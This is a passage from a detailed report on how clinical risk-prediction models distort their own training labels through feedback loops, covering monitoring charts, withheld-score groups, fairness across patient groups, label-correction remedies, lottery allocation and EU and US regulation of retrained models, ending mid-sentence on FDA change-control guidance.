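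Retraining also delays alarms. After a large simulated shift, the monitor needed a median of 80 more observations to raise an alarm for a regularly updated model than for a fixed one. After a smaller shift, it raised an alarm for the updated model in fewer than half of the runs, often because the updates had already restored the model's calibration. The hospital has to keep separate records for retraining and monitoring, since using the same records for both would undermine the test.

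The researchers also replayed surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco, through a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. The chart for the model when it was left unchanged raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the problem had begun in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A version retrained every ten observations raised no alarm.

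As Ansari and colleagues point out, such charts can show that performance has changed but not by how much. A hospital could use the charts for early warning and the causal correction to estimate the size of the change.

### Choosing what to monitor

The quantity a chart tracks affects which problems it detects. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three criteria for monitoring a readmission model that helps clinicians decide who gets an appointment within five days. It considers each criterion with data from ordinary care and with data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up.

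| What the hospital checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Easy to interpret | A decline in one group can be offset by a gain in another |
| Predictive values within named groups | Can reveal a decline in one group | Needs enough data to set a threshold for each group |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Detected problems fastest overall | Harder to interpret, and a fault in a tiny group can set it off |

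All three criteria require the assumption of no unmeasured confounding when they are estimated with data from ordinary care. The first two also rely on weighting. If 40 of A's 200 flagged patients go without help, each of them represents five flagged patients. In B, each of the 120 patients who go without help represents fewer than two. A few unusual patients can therefore greatly change the estimate for A, the group that staff help most often.

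In the third criterion, "too extreme" means too high for predictions above 50% and too low for predictions below 50%. Most patients in a readmission programme have risks below 50%, so the check mainly detects underestimated risk, which is the error that retraining on averted outcomes produces.

Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of decline. Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, the third criterion was consistently the most powerful. A chart that ignored treatment detected the decline fastest when the whole population changed, partly because the predictive value had already dropped at launch, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Randomising follow-up helped only when the problem affected patients who got an appointment. When the problem affected the larger group who did not get one, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer of them to observe.

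### Withholding scores from a random group

All these methods have to infer what would have happened without the model, but a withheld-score group lets the hospital observe it. A computer randomly selects some patients and hides their scores from staff, who give them usual care. The hospital can compare the hidden scores with the outcomes to get error rates for each patient group that aren't distorted by treatment the scores prompted. It can also retrain the model on these patients alone, and estimate the programme's effect by comparing them with everyone else.

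The holdout group has to be drawn at random before staff decide whom to treat. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) warns that patients who had a score but no treatment can't substitute for this group, since staff may have had reasons for not treating them. Even with a random draw, doctors can contaminate the group by learning what high-scoring patients look like and treating similar patients whose scores are hidden. Randomising whole clinics would reduce that risk.

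To decide how many scores to withhold, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues minimise

total cost = k1 × n + k2(n) × (N − n)

where N is the number of patients, n is the number whose scores are withheld, k1 is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k2(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Cost can simply mean the chance of the bad outcome. If n is too small, everyone else gets a poor model, and if it is too large, too many people go without a score.

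Their worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best size is 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313. Both figures are rough because the researchers had to use synthetic data to work out how accuracy improves with sample size. Aspirin reduces the risk by 37%, so their formula should multiply the risk of women taking it by 0.63, but it appears to use 0.37 instead.

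Under these assumptions, the best number of scores to withhold grows with the square root of the population, so a small hospital has to withhold a larger share. Scaled down to 12,000 patients, the pre-eclampsia result implies withholding about 1,800 scores, or 15%. If group B makes up a tenth of patients, only about 180 of those scores would be from B. Oversampling B would make the model more accurate for B, but more of B's patients would have to go without scores.

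One objection to hold-out sets is that some patients lose the benefit of a useful score so that others can have a better one. Researchers usually justify randomisation in clinical trials by doubt about which option is better, but here the hospital already believes the score helps. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* responds that never updating the model, or retraining it on contaminated records, also has drawbacks. Patients without scores can still have any treatment their doctor recommends.

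The paper finds this defence plausible for Scotland's SPARRA score, because going without a score is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm. It rejects withholding scores for the Epic sepsis model, even with consent, because patients could die without an alert and are too ill to consent freely. Withholding scores tends to be most dangerous for the models where a bad update would do the most harm.

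Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but produce an unrepresentative group. Random selection without consent avoids that bias but could damage trust. Randomising by clinic gives everyone at a clinic the same care, but care then differs between clinics.

Hiding some patients' scores is easier to defend when a programme has a fixed number of places. If the programme is full, a place that would have gone to a patient with a hidden score goes to the next person on the list, so the total amount of help stays the same, although some of it goes to people at slightly lower risk.

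### Too few events in a small group

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, 10% of them from group B, and 2% of patients have the outcome. In a year, B has 1,200 patients and only 24 events. If the model catches 70% of them, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24) = 0.18

The 95% interval for B therefore runs from about 52% to 88%. For A, which has 216 events, it runs from about 64% to 76%. The hospital could easily miss a real difference of 15 points between the groups, and it would need four years of data to halve B's margin. Withholding scores from 15% of patients would leave fewer than four events a year in B's clean sample.

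Comparing the number of events with the number predicted would reveal only large errors. Even if the model's prediction of 24 events in B is right on average, chance could produce anywhere from about 15 to 33.

Measures of what staff do are more informative. If the model flags 20% of patients, it flags about 20 in B and 180 in A each month. A difference in reach as large as the one in the phone-call example, 80% against 40%, would probably show up within a month, long before anyone could measure its effect on outcomes. Averted outcomes can't distort this measure, because the hospital counts calls rather than readmissions. For rare outcomes, the only practical option may be to pool data from several hospitals that define the groups and outcomes in the same way.

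### Which groups to watch

Most fairness studies look at groups that are easy to find in the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare studies. Of these, 90% used demographic groups such as sex or race, 19% used socioeconomic groups and 14% used clinical groups. None considered disability or limited English.

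They also interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three tools at Stanford Health Care. One tool, which they call SendOff, predicts readmission within 30 days and helps choose older patients for a programme that supports them after discharge. Interviewees worried about patients with limited English, those without insurance or stable housing, and those who had not been Stanford patients and might be missing from the training data. A developer said that earlier versions had worked less well for frail patients and those with diabetes or mental illness.

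For a second tool, which flags unnecessary blood tests, clinicians named patients on dialysis, chemotherapy or blood thinners, whose results can change quickly. The groups to monitor therefore depend on what the tool does. These are concerns from one health system, not measured gaps, but they cover patients who would not appear as a group on a dashboard by race and sex. For example, a patient with limited English may get an accurate score and still not understand the discharge instructions. The hospital can monitor this only if it records who needs an interpreter.

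Every added group brings another chance of a false alarm. With eleven independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance for formal monitoring and to search more widely only occasionally.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) offers a way to do that search. The method estimates untreated outcomes, then repeatedly splits patients by the feature that best separates accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. With 1,000 simulated patients, it found a split in 94% of runs when the miscalibration was severe and in about 5% when there was none. But the simulated outcome affected roughly 40% of untreated patients, so the method would need far more data for an outcome that affects 2%. In records from a heart attack trial, it found 5,013 patients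 whose risk of death one model underestimated. These patients were from outside the United States, had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Few people would have thought to check that combination. Neher and Wolfson treat such findings as exploratory, so a hospital should confirm them on new patients before acting.

### A schedule for one hospital

IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It adds that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, so a schedule should begin with the cheapest checks. For a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month, it could look like this:

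| When | What to log for each group | What to compare | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Share flagged, reached and enrolled; interpreter need | Groups with each other, and each group with its first three months | A difference larger than chance would explain, two months in a row |
| As each 30-day outcome arrives | Outcome minus predicted risk for untreated patients | CUSUM charts for all patients and for each group chosen in advance | Any chart crosses its limit, with limits set for a 10% chance of a false alarm per year across all charts |
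| Every quarter, using the past 12 months | Recorded and corrected false negative rates and predictive values, with intervals | Groups with each other, under low, middle and high estimates of what help achieves | The interval for a gap excludes zero, or the gap changes direction with the estimate |
| Every year | Hidden scores and outcomes in the withheld-score group, pooled over years or hospitals | Predictions with outcomes, and patients with hidden scores with everyone else | The model underestimates one group's risk, or help works much less well for one group |
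| Before each retraining | Old and new scores for the same patients | Who would gain or lose a place | A group's share of places falls by more than a tenth without clean evidence that its need has fallen |

The thresholds are judgement calls, and the hospital should test them on simulated changes before relying on them, as Feng and colleagues do. Legal duties may require further checks.

When a check triggers a review, the team should look for missing data and changes in which people staff reach before concluding that the model caused the problem. The team should postpone retraining until it knows the cause.

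## Changing the training data, the update and the allocation rule

A hospital can respond to problems with its labels by cleaning the records, predicting a different outcome, updating the model more cautiously or changing how it gives out places. It first needs to know what has gone wrong, because a remedy that suits averted outcomes can do damage when the problem is error amplification.

### Marking or removing the patients who got help

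A simple remedy is to add a feature that records whether staff acted on a patient's score, so that the model can learn that a very sick patient who did well had help. Vaid and colleagues tried this in their simulations of averted deaths, as well as removing such patients from the training data. When they retrained one model repeatedly, the remedies restored most of the lost AUPRC but not the lost specificity. For a new mortality model whose training data a kidney model had altered, the remedies helped to varying degrees if the kidney model had averted few deaths, and made no noticeable difference if it had averted many.

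Retrained models relied too heavily on the extra feature and did worse on later patients. One likely reason is that the hospital has to set the feature to "no" for every new patient, because staff cannot act on a score before it exists.

Entering "no" for a treatment usually doesn't give a patient's untreated risk. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a heart disease model from New Zealand, built on data from more than 400,000 people, that includes blood pressure medication as a feature. For one woman who smokes, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11% if she takes the medication and 8% if she doesn't. People who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model leaves out. That history, rather than the drug, almost certainly explains the higher figure.

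Removing treated patients has the same flaw, because patients who went without treatment differ from those who received it. In a review that van Geloven and colleagues cite, all 58 models predicting patients' outcomes on ECMO used only patients who had received it, yet 11 of those studies aimed to help doctors decide who should receive it.

The timing of calls can add another bias. Suppose case managers need a week to reach everyone. A patient who returns to hospital on day two never gets a call and stays in the data as untreated, while a patient who stays well long enough to get a call drops out of the data. The untreated patients then look sicker than they were.

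Removing the patients who were helped also affects groups unequally if staff help one group more. In the phone-call example, staff reached 160 of the 200 flagged patients in A and 80 of the 200 in B. Without those patients, the average risk in the remaining data is 11.4% in A and 13.9% in B, although the true average untreated risk is 16% in both groups. A model with good features can still learn that flagged patients have a risk of 40%. A model with weak features will partly learn the group averages and rank patients in A too low.

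The hospital also needs to know which scores staff acted on. If nobody kept track, it would have to remove every flagged patient from the training data, and these are the patients most likely to have the outcome it wants to predict.

### Searching for false deaths

With error amplification, the misleading records are deaths. In the earlier intensive care example with a false positive rate of 20%, 1,000 patients produced 100 true deaths and 180 false ones. In their 2020 simulations, Adam and colleagues compared three ways of removing the false deaths before an update:

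- remove every patient the model flagged
- remove recorded deaths at random, as many as the rise in the death rate since launch suggests are false
- remove the same number of flagged patients, starting with the lowest scores, where the model was least confident

Removing every flagged patient worked best and came closest to an ideal comparison in which the researchers removed exactly the false deaths. Random removal did nearly as well, and removing the least confident predictions did worse than random removal. The ranking was the same with a false positive rate of 5%.

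Random removal did surprisingly well, given that about 64 of the 100 deaths it leaves in the example would still be false. On this dataset, removing flagged patients improved AUROC even without a feedback loop, so some of that method's advantage may be unrelated to error amplification. Removing flagged patients also leaves the new data with only the deaths the model missed.

The removal test at St. Michael's differed in dropping only flagged patients who did well. Under error amplification, this would backfire because it would keep every falsely recorded death and discard the survivors whose records contradict those deaths.

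In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested methods that look for wrong labels automatically. One retrains the model with and without each record and compares the two versions on clean data. Another, Data Shapley, averages that comparison over many subsets of the data. On income data, both methods beat chance at finding labels changed at random, but neither did well at finding labels changed by the model's own errors. On credit data, no method found labels of the second kind better than chance. These labels are hard to find because they agree with the model's predictions, and a wrong label usually stands out by disagreeing.

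Reweighting keeps all the records but gives less influence to those that worsen the model's fit to a clean validation set. On the intensive care data it ranked second, behind removing all flagged patients, but it needs the most computing. It also did worse than plain retraining when there was no error amplification, because it slowed learning from new data. This makes it risky for a hospital that isn't sure it has a feedback loop.

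Hausman's correction, which came third, is much cheaper. It assumes that

recorded risk = α + (1 − α) × true risk

where α is the chance that a patient who would survive with treatment ends up recorded as a death. The analyst fits the model so that the left-hand side, instead of the raw score, matches the records. Adam and colleagues recommend it wherever error amplification is a risk, although it helped less on the income data.

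They did not test the correction by group, and a single value of α could leave a gap between groups. In the example where doctors followed 40% of false alarms in A and 80% in B, α is 4% in A and 8% in B. Using each group's own α corrects recorded mortality from 13.6% in A and 17.2% in B to 10% in both. Using the average of 6% gives 8.1% in A and 11.9% in B, a slightly wider gap than in the uncorrected records. The hospital therefore has to measure how often doctors follow the model in each group.

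Limiting a model's ability to memorise its data also helps. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, substantially reduced error amplification, as did a penalty on large weights. The best type of model depends on the fault, though. Adam and colleagues favour simple models. Vaid and colleagues, whose simulations mostly involved averted deaths, instead got better results from a flexible model that combines decision trees than from a linear one.

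### Measuring need outside the programme

Cleaning the data cannot recover diagnoses that were never made, so to correct for selective labels, the hospital can test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally leave untested. In the earlier example, doctors left 400 patients in A and 500 in B untested, and missed 10 cases in A and 25 in B. Testing one in five of these patients would find about 2 cases in A and 5 in B. If the analyst counts each of those cases five times, the estimated rate of disease returns to 10% in both groups. The estimate is noisy with so few cases, so the hospital would have to pool several years of data.

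For predictions that influence treatment, the 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues suggests asking clinicians for their judgment before they see the score and again immediately afterwards. The difference shows how much the score changed their judgment, and the hospital can exclude records where the prediction looks unreliable from the next update. Asking only afterwards would not work, because the clinicians may already have adopted the model's prediction. To avoid disrupting care, the hospital would do this for a small random share of patients.

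A proxy label such as cost needs replacing. A count of chronic illnesses is better, but the programme can inflate it. The safest count would come from giving the same checks, such as blood pressure and kidney function, to a random sample of patients with and without places in the programme.

### Predicting what would happen without help

A hospital can change what the model predicts instead of repairing the labels. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that developers should state which decision a model supports and then predict the risk under each option. Most models don't account for treatment, so they predict risk under current care. One such model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of that score, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

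If a trial has measured how well help works, the correction can be simple. Let r be the share of patients whom staff reach and e the proportion by which help cuts their risk. If staff reach patients regardless of risk, then

untreated risk = recorded risk / (1 − r × e)

In the phone-call example, the estimates are 24% / 0.6 = 40% in A and 32% / 0.8 = 40% in B. An error in e changes the estimate most for the group that gets the most help. If the analyst believed that calls cut risk by 40% instead of 50%, the estimates would be 35.3% in A and 38.1% in B.

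*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) develops this idea for patients who return for several visits. One version models how each treatment changes risk factors used as features, such as how a drug might lower blood pressure. It can handle several treatments at once, but it was less well calibrated than earlier models, with an average error of 0.5 percentage points. A second version, which combines an ordinary predictive model with a separate model of treatment effects, reduced the error to 0.1 points. The method assumes that the analyst knows which factors cause which.

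Such assumptions are the main drawback. According to van Geloven and colleagues, only randomised trials let analysts predict untreated risk without causal methods, and trials tend to be small and exclude many kinds of patients.

A hospital that predicts untreated risk can skip some retraining, because that risk does not depend on who gets help, as Mishler and Dalmasso argue. If the hospital doubles its case managers and readmissions fall, a model of recorded readmissions goes out of date, while a model of untreated risk stays correct. Even that model needs updating when ordinary care or the record system changes. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) describes how to adapt an existing model to a new pattern of treatment when retraining is too costly or impossible. The new pattern might be one in which only 10% of people can get treatment.

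### Updating more cautiously

The most cautious choice is to freeze the model, which stops the loop from changing the scores. But Adam and colleagues found that freezing helped only when there was feedback, and the gaps at the Veterans Affairs hospitals often widened in models that nobody updated.

Recalibration changes a model less than refitting does, but averted outcomes can still push its scores too low. In the phone-call example, a single recalibration for everyone would lower the score of flagged patients from 40% to 28%. With a fixed cut-off of 30%, all of them would lose their calls. If the hospital instead calls a set number of the highest-scoring patients, the same patients get calls because the ranking stays the same. Recalibrating each group separately would rank group A below group B, even though it sounds fairer.

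A full refit can absorb much more of a change in the data. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues give an example with 2,000 synthetic loan records. At first, approval depended only on income, and the model gave age a weight of 0.011, compared with 9.347 for income. When the researchers changed the data so that approval also depended on age, a refit for accuracy gave age a weight of −3.451, which counts against older applicants. They report that retraining for accuracy alone made the model less fair, and retraining for fairness alone made it less accurate. The model's own decisions didn't cause this change in the data, but a refit would learn the effects of a feedback loop in the same way.

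The hospital can also choose its cut-off more cautiously. Instead of the one that performs best at launch, the 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues proposes looking for the one that performs best over many updates:

1. Ask clinicians for the lowest performance they would accept.
2. List the cut-offs that meet it at launch.
3. Set aside some validation data, split it into batches and simulate a series of updates for each cut-off, including the labels that the model's errors would change.
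4. Choose the cut-off with the best average performance over all the updates.

If there is too little data for the simulation, the paper suggests choosing the cut-off on the list with the lowest false positive rate. With a deep neural network, this simpler rule eventually gave a better F1 score than choosing the cut-off with the best F1 score at every update. The rule suits a model whose false positives cause patients to lose treatment. In a care programme, it would mean fewer calls, and patients who needed help but weren't flagged would miss out.

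### Accepting an update only if no group gets worse

A hospital could also require that an update make no group worse off. Judging an update by the gap alone can mislead, as the pneumonia model at Veterans Affairs showed.

Taken literally, the rule would block almost every update. Even if an update makes no real difference, each group has about an even chance of looking slightly worse, so with six separate groups, the chance that none looks worse is about 1 in 64. The hospital therefore needs to allow a margin. For example, it could accept an update if the data rule out a rise of more than three percentage points in any group's false negative rate. For a small group, collecting enough records to rule this out may take years.

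The choice of test data matters as much as the margin. If the hospital tests a refit on recorded outcomes, one that lowers A's scores because A got more help would look like an improvement in A's calibration. The hospital therefore has to test updates on records that the programme has not shaped, such as those from a withheld-score group. Even then, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out that passing a test on a developer's own data does not establish that an improvement will last across other institutions, populations and ways of working.

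### Testing what an update does to patients

In *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, Sullivan (2026) argues that evaluation should cover the whole care pathway as well as the model, and that duties on subgroup performance and model changes should be set in advance. Evaluating the whole pathway requires evidence about what happens to patients.

A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above a cut-off score, who get help, with patients just below it, who don't. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is probably an effect of the help. The usual version assumes that the model and cut-off never change. If the hospital updates them, earlier patients' outcomes affect who gets help later, and a score of 20% may mean different things in different years.

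Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, adapt the design by calculating the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and cut-off, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. Updates can help the analyst. If the cut-off rises from 10% to 15%, patients with a 12% risk get help before the change but not after it, so the two groups can be compared directly.

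The method was tested in simulations of heart disease prevention. In one, a clinic could refer only 30% of patients, so it adjusted its cut-off every 100 patients, raising it from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The method was less precise when the model itself changed. After repeated recalibration, it estimated an effect of 13.2 points on heart disease events, with an interval from 3.9 to 22.5, when the true effect was 9.0. Over 2,000 repetitions, it still had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives.

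The design needs a rule that staff cannot get around by altering a patient's inputs, and it covers only patients near the cut-off. Estimating each group separately also takes far more patients. If B makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital would have to see 30,000 to include 3,000 from B. The researchers advise hospitals to wait before the first update, keep each change small and limit how often they update, since frequent updates can fit random noise.

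The method measures the effect of help, but it doesn't directly show whether a new version of the model is better than the old one. To test that, a hospital could run both versions and randomise only the patients who would get a place under one version but not the other.

### Giving some places by lottery

If staff record need only for people who have a place, better analysis cannot replace the missing records. To get them, the hospital has to give some places to people the model would pass over. In the earlier care example, group A's share of the places grew to 100% because staff recorded group B's need 10% less completely. The hospital could split a tenth of the places equally between the groups by lottery and allocate the rest as before.

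| Policy | A's share of places in the long run |
|---|---|
| No lottery | 100% |
| Lottery for 10% of places, retraining on all records | 69.6% |
| Lottery for 20% of places, retraining on all records | 60% |
| Lottery for 10% of places, retraining only on the lottery winners' records | 52.4% |

The lottery is much more useful for producing data than for sharing out places. Retraining only on the winners' records stops the 10% shortfall from multiplying, because the model no longer learns from its own allocation. But with 1,000 places, each update would use only 100 people's records.

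One objection to a lottery is that it passes over people with higher scores for people with lower ones. In their 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues add that clinicians may stop trusting the model if two similar patients get different recommendations. They conclude that clinics would not accept randomisation even if it could fix the feedback loop. That seems too strong for a care programme whose cut-off reflects staffing. Nobody can say with confidence that a patient at 26% needs a call more than one at 24%, so a lottery among patients near the cut-off is hardly more arbitrary than the cut-off.

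In intensive care, exploration would mean continuing full treatment for a few randomly chosen patients whom the model predicts will die. This would use scarce beds and might prolong suffering, but it could also save some of those patients. Adding their survival to the training data would then correct the next model.

### Long-term fairness with selective labels

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* builds exploration into the allocation rule. Valdrighi and colleagues first work out how far missing labels can distort a fairness gap. A second model fills in the labels of people whom the decision-maker rejected. For a gap in the share of people with the outcome,

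measured gap = true gap + (rA × εA − rB × εB)

where r is the share of a group that the decision-maker rejects and ε is the average error of the filled-in labels. Counting every untested patient as healthy is the crudest way to fill them in. In the example of unequal testing, the errors are −2.5% for the 40% of A who go untested and −5% for the 50% of B. The formula gives a false gap of 1.5 points, which matches the recorded rates of 9.0% and 7.5%.

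Nobody can observe ε, because it concerns people without labels, so Valdrighi and colleagues put a limit on it. They take the model's errors on people accepted in any earlier round, giving more weight to people who resemble those now rejected. They then add a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of accepted people grows and widens as accepted and rejected people become less alike. The true gap stays below 5 points if the measured gap and the combined limit on the labelling errors are each below 2.5 points.

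This works only if everyone who might be rejected has had some chance of acceptance. The SELLF algorithm therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a decision rule by trial and error. The program's reward falls when the measured gap is too large or when it accepts too narrow a range of people.

They tested it in three simulations based on real data. For loans, they measured the gap in approval rates among people who would repay. For bail, they measured the gap in the accuracy of decisions, and for a school programme, the gap in the share of qualified students. Each lender started with a balance of 1,000.

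| Method | Loans: true gap | Loans: final balance | Bail: true gap | School: true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR, a fairness method that sees only accepted people's labels | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| POCAR with everyone's true labels | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| SELLF with no lottery for the least likely candidates | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

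In the loan simulation, the fairness method that used only accepted people's labels did no better than a method that ignored fairness. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but the lender's profit was about 60% lower. In the school simulation, no method reduced the gap below 0.05, because students' starting points mattered more than the decisions. Too much exploration also widened the gap. With the strongest push to accept a wide range of people, the algorithm accepted too many and ended with the largest gap of any setting in that test.

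The version in the last row of the table is the most useful for a hospital. It rejected anyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25% and drew lots only among the rest, and it still did well in two of the three simulations.

SELLF is not yet ready for clinical use. Its training took 500,000 simulated steps, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by live trial and error may not be feasible when decisions have serious consequences. They also assume that a decision does not change the current label, which excludes cases where the decision prevents the outcome.

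### Staying fair from one version to the next

A hospital might add a fairness correction each time it refits its model, but common corrections can stop retraining from settling. Jin and colleagues study a setting in which new data depend on both the model and the earlier data. Retraining is then sure to settle if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε, β and γ play much the same roles as before. When β and γ are equal, this condition requires the sensitivity ε to be below 0.5, compared with below 1 in the simpler setting.

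The guarantee also requires a loss curve that is smooth and strongly convex. Adding a penalty on the difference between two groups' losses can break strong convexity, because the difference between two convex curves need not be convex. Training for whichever group is worst off can break smoothness, because the curve can have a kink where a different group becomes the worst off.

Jin and colleagues designed corrections that avoid this problem and can be added to each refit. They prove that the corrections improve fairness while still allowing retraining to settle on a stable model. Developers can use them without a complete causal model of how people react. The corrections target differences between groups in prediction loss and in how many people take part. For a care programme, the loss would still be calculated from contaminated records, so a stable model could misstate need, as in the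 phone-call example.

Stability is also a modest goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that checking whether a model is stable only requires refitting it once on the data it produced, while showing that it is the best model requires comparing it with every alternative on the data that each would produce.

### Groups that the model serves badly

If a hospital knows that a model works poorly for one group, it can choose not to use the model for that group, which is called selective deployment. *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) instead proposes using the model for everyone, with safety nets in the clinical workflow for under-represented groups. Clinicians would work alongside the model, and the hospital would keep improving it with real-world data.

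The better choice depends on what a high score leads to. If a wrong prediction of death could lead to patients losing treatment, excluding the group protects them and keeps the model from influencing their labels. In a care programme, excluded patients could lose their places and the main record of their need, which those places provide. A safety net, such as a nurse who reviews patients in B just below the cut-off, would suit them better.

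However, mitigated deployment relies on learning from real-world data, which is how the feedback loop begins. This learning needs the same protection as any other retraining, including a record of whom the nurse helped.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Most of the evidence behind this table comes from simulations and worked examples.

| What went wrong | What can work | What falls short | What can backfire |
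|---|---|---|---|
| Help averted the outcome | Predicting untreated outcomes; retraining on a withheld-score group | A feature for patients staff acted on; removing treated patients | Recalibrating each group separately on recorded outcomes |
| The model's errors became outcomes | A cut-off chosen for the long run; removing all flagged patients; simpler models | Automatic searches for wrong labels; one correction for all groups | Removing only the flagged patients who did well |
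| People passed over have no label | Testing a random sample; some places by lottery, with retraining on the winners' records | Checking fairness only among people with labels | Counting missing results as healthy; too much exploration |
| The label is a poor proxy for need | A measure of health taken in the same way for everyone | A more accurate prediction of the same proxy | Retraining on spending or diagnoses that the programme itself added |
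| Staff reach one group less often | Interpreters, different calling hours or other changes to outreach | Any change to the model alone | Moving cut-offs to equalise recorded predictive values |

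## What regulators require of models that are retrained

Withholding scores from some patients and testing on clean data both cost money, so many hospitals will skip them unless required to. For example, a hospital might have a fixed number of places in a care-management programme and each January refit the model that allocates them, using the past year's records, which include the patients it enrolled. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor US device and non-discrimination law clearly requires this hospital to check whether the programme has contaminated the model's training labels.

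### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. The provider (the organisation that develops the system) must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. It must also take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains.

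It is debatable whether a model that changes only when an analyst refits it once a year "continues to learn". Even if it does not, the hospital must still follow Article 10, which requires providers to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. A recital reproduced in AI Act Explorer's *AI Act Documents* especially emphasizes data in which outputs influence later inputs. Each January's training set would fit that description.

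The phrase "biased outputs" is a bigger problem. It fits error amplification, which starts with a wrong prediction. But the loop created by averted readmissions starts with an accurate prediction, so a provider who read Article 15 literally could overlook that loop.

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could cover a kidney model that alters the training data of a mortality model. According to another recital on AI Act Explorer, monitoring after launch is meant partly to catch risks from systems that keep learning.

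Article 72 does not set a monitoring interval, a fairness measure or a list of groups to compare. The Commission was originally required to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Article 72 also does not require providers to measure untreated outcomes, so an ordinary dashboard of recorded outcomes might satisfy it, despite the errors that treatment introduces into those records.

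### Which health systems count as high-risk, and from when

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. One high-risk category covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

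| System | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A local authority's model for sharing out limited hours of home care | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A public authority's model that checks eligibility for screening and suggests invitations | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A model that finds people who need preventive care, without affecting who gets it | Not in this category | – |
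| AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

The care-management model is closer to the home-care example than to the fourth row, because a programme with a fixed number of places uses the model's outputs to prioritise people. It resembles the fourth row in that it identifies people who might benefit from extra care, but the European Commission makes that exception only if nobody uses the outputs to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access.

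The answer also depends on who runs the hospital. The draft guidelines take their definition of "public authority" from EU case law. It includes bodies that the state sets up under public law and private bodies with special powers to provide public services. Many public hospitals would probably qualify. A private hospital using the same model on its own behalf probably would not, although its model could still be high-risk as a medical device.

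The first three dates in the table were originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Hospitals therefore do not have to comply with Article 15 yet.

A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly after that date. Retraining a model with the same features and type of formula changes its weights but arguably not its design, so a hospital could claim that a model it retrains every year remains exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but there is no such end date for a device used only by private hospitals.

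The rules for medical devices could change again. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that EU lawmakers decided in May 2026 to keep devices within the full scope of the Act. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt them from the high-risk requirements and let the Commission add specific rules later.

### Change control plans in the United States

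In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to submit the new version to the FDA. That is impractical for a model that changes every year. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, therefore allows a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the planned changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may still need one.

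The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. It recommends three parts:

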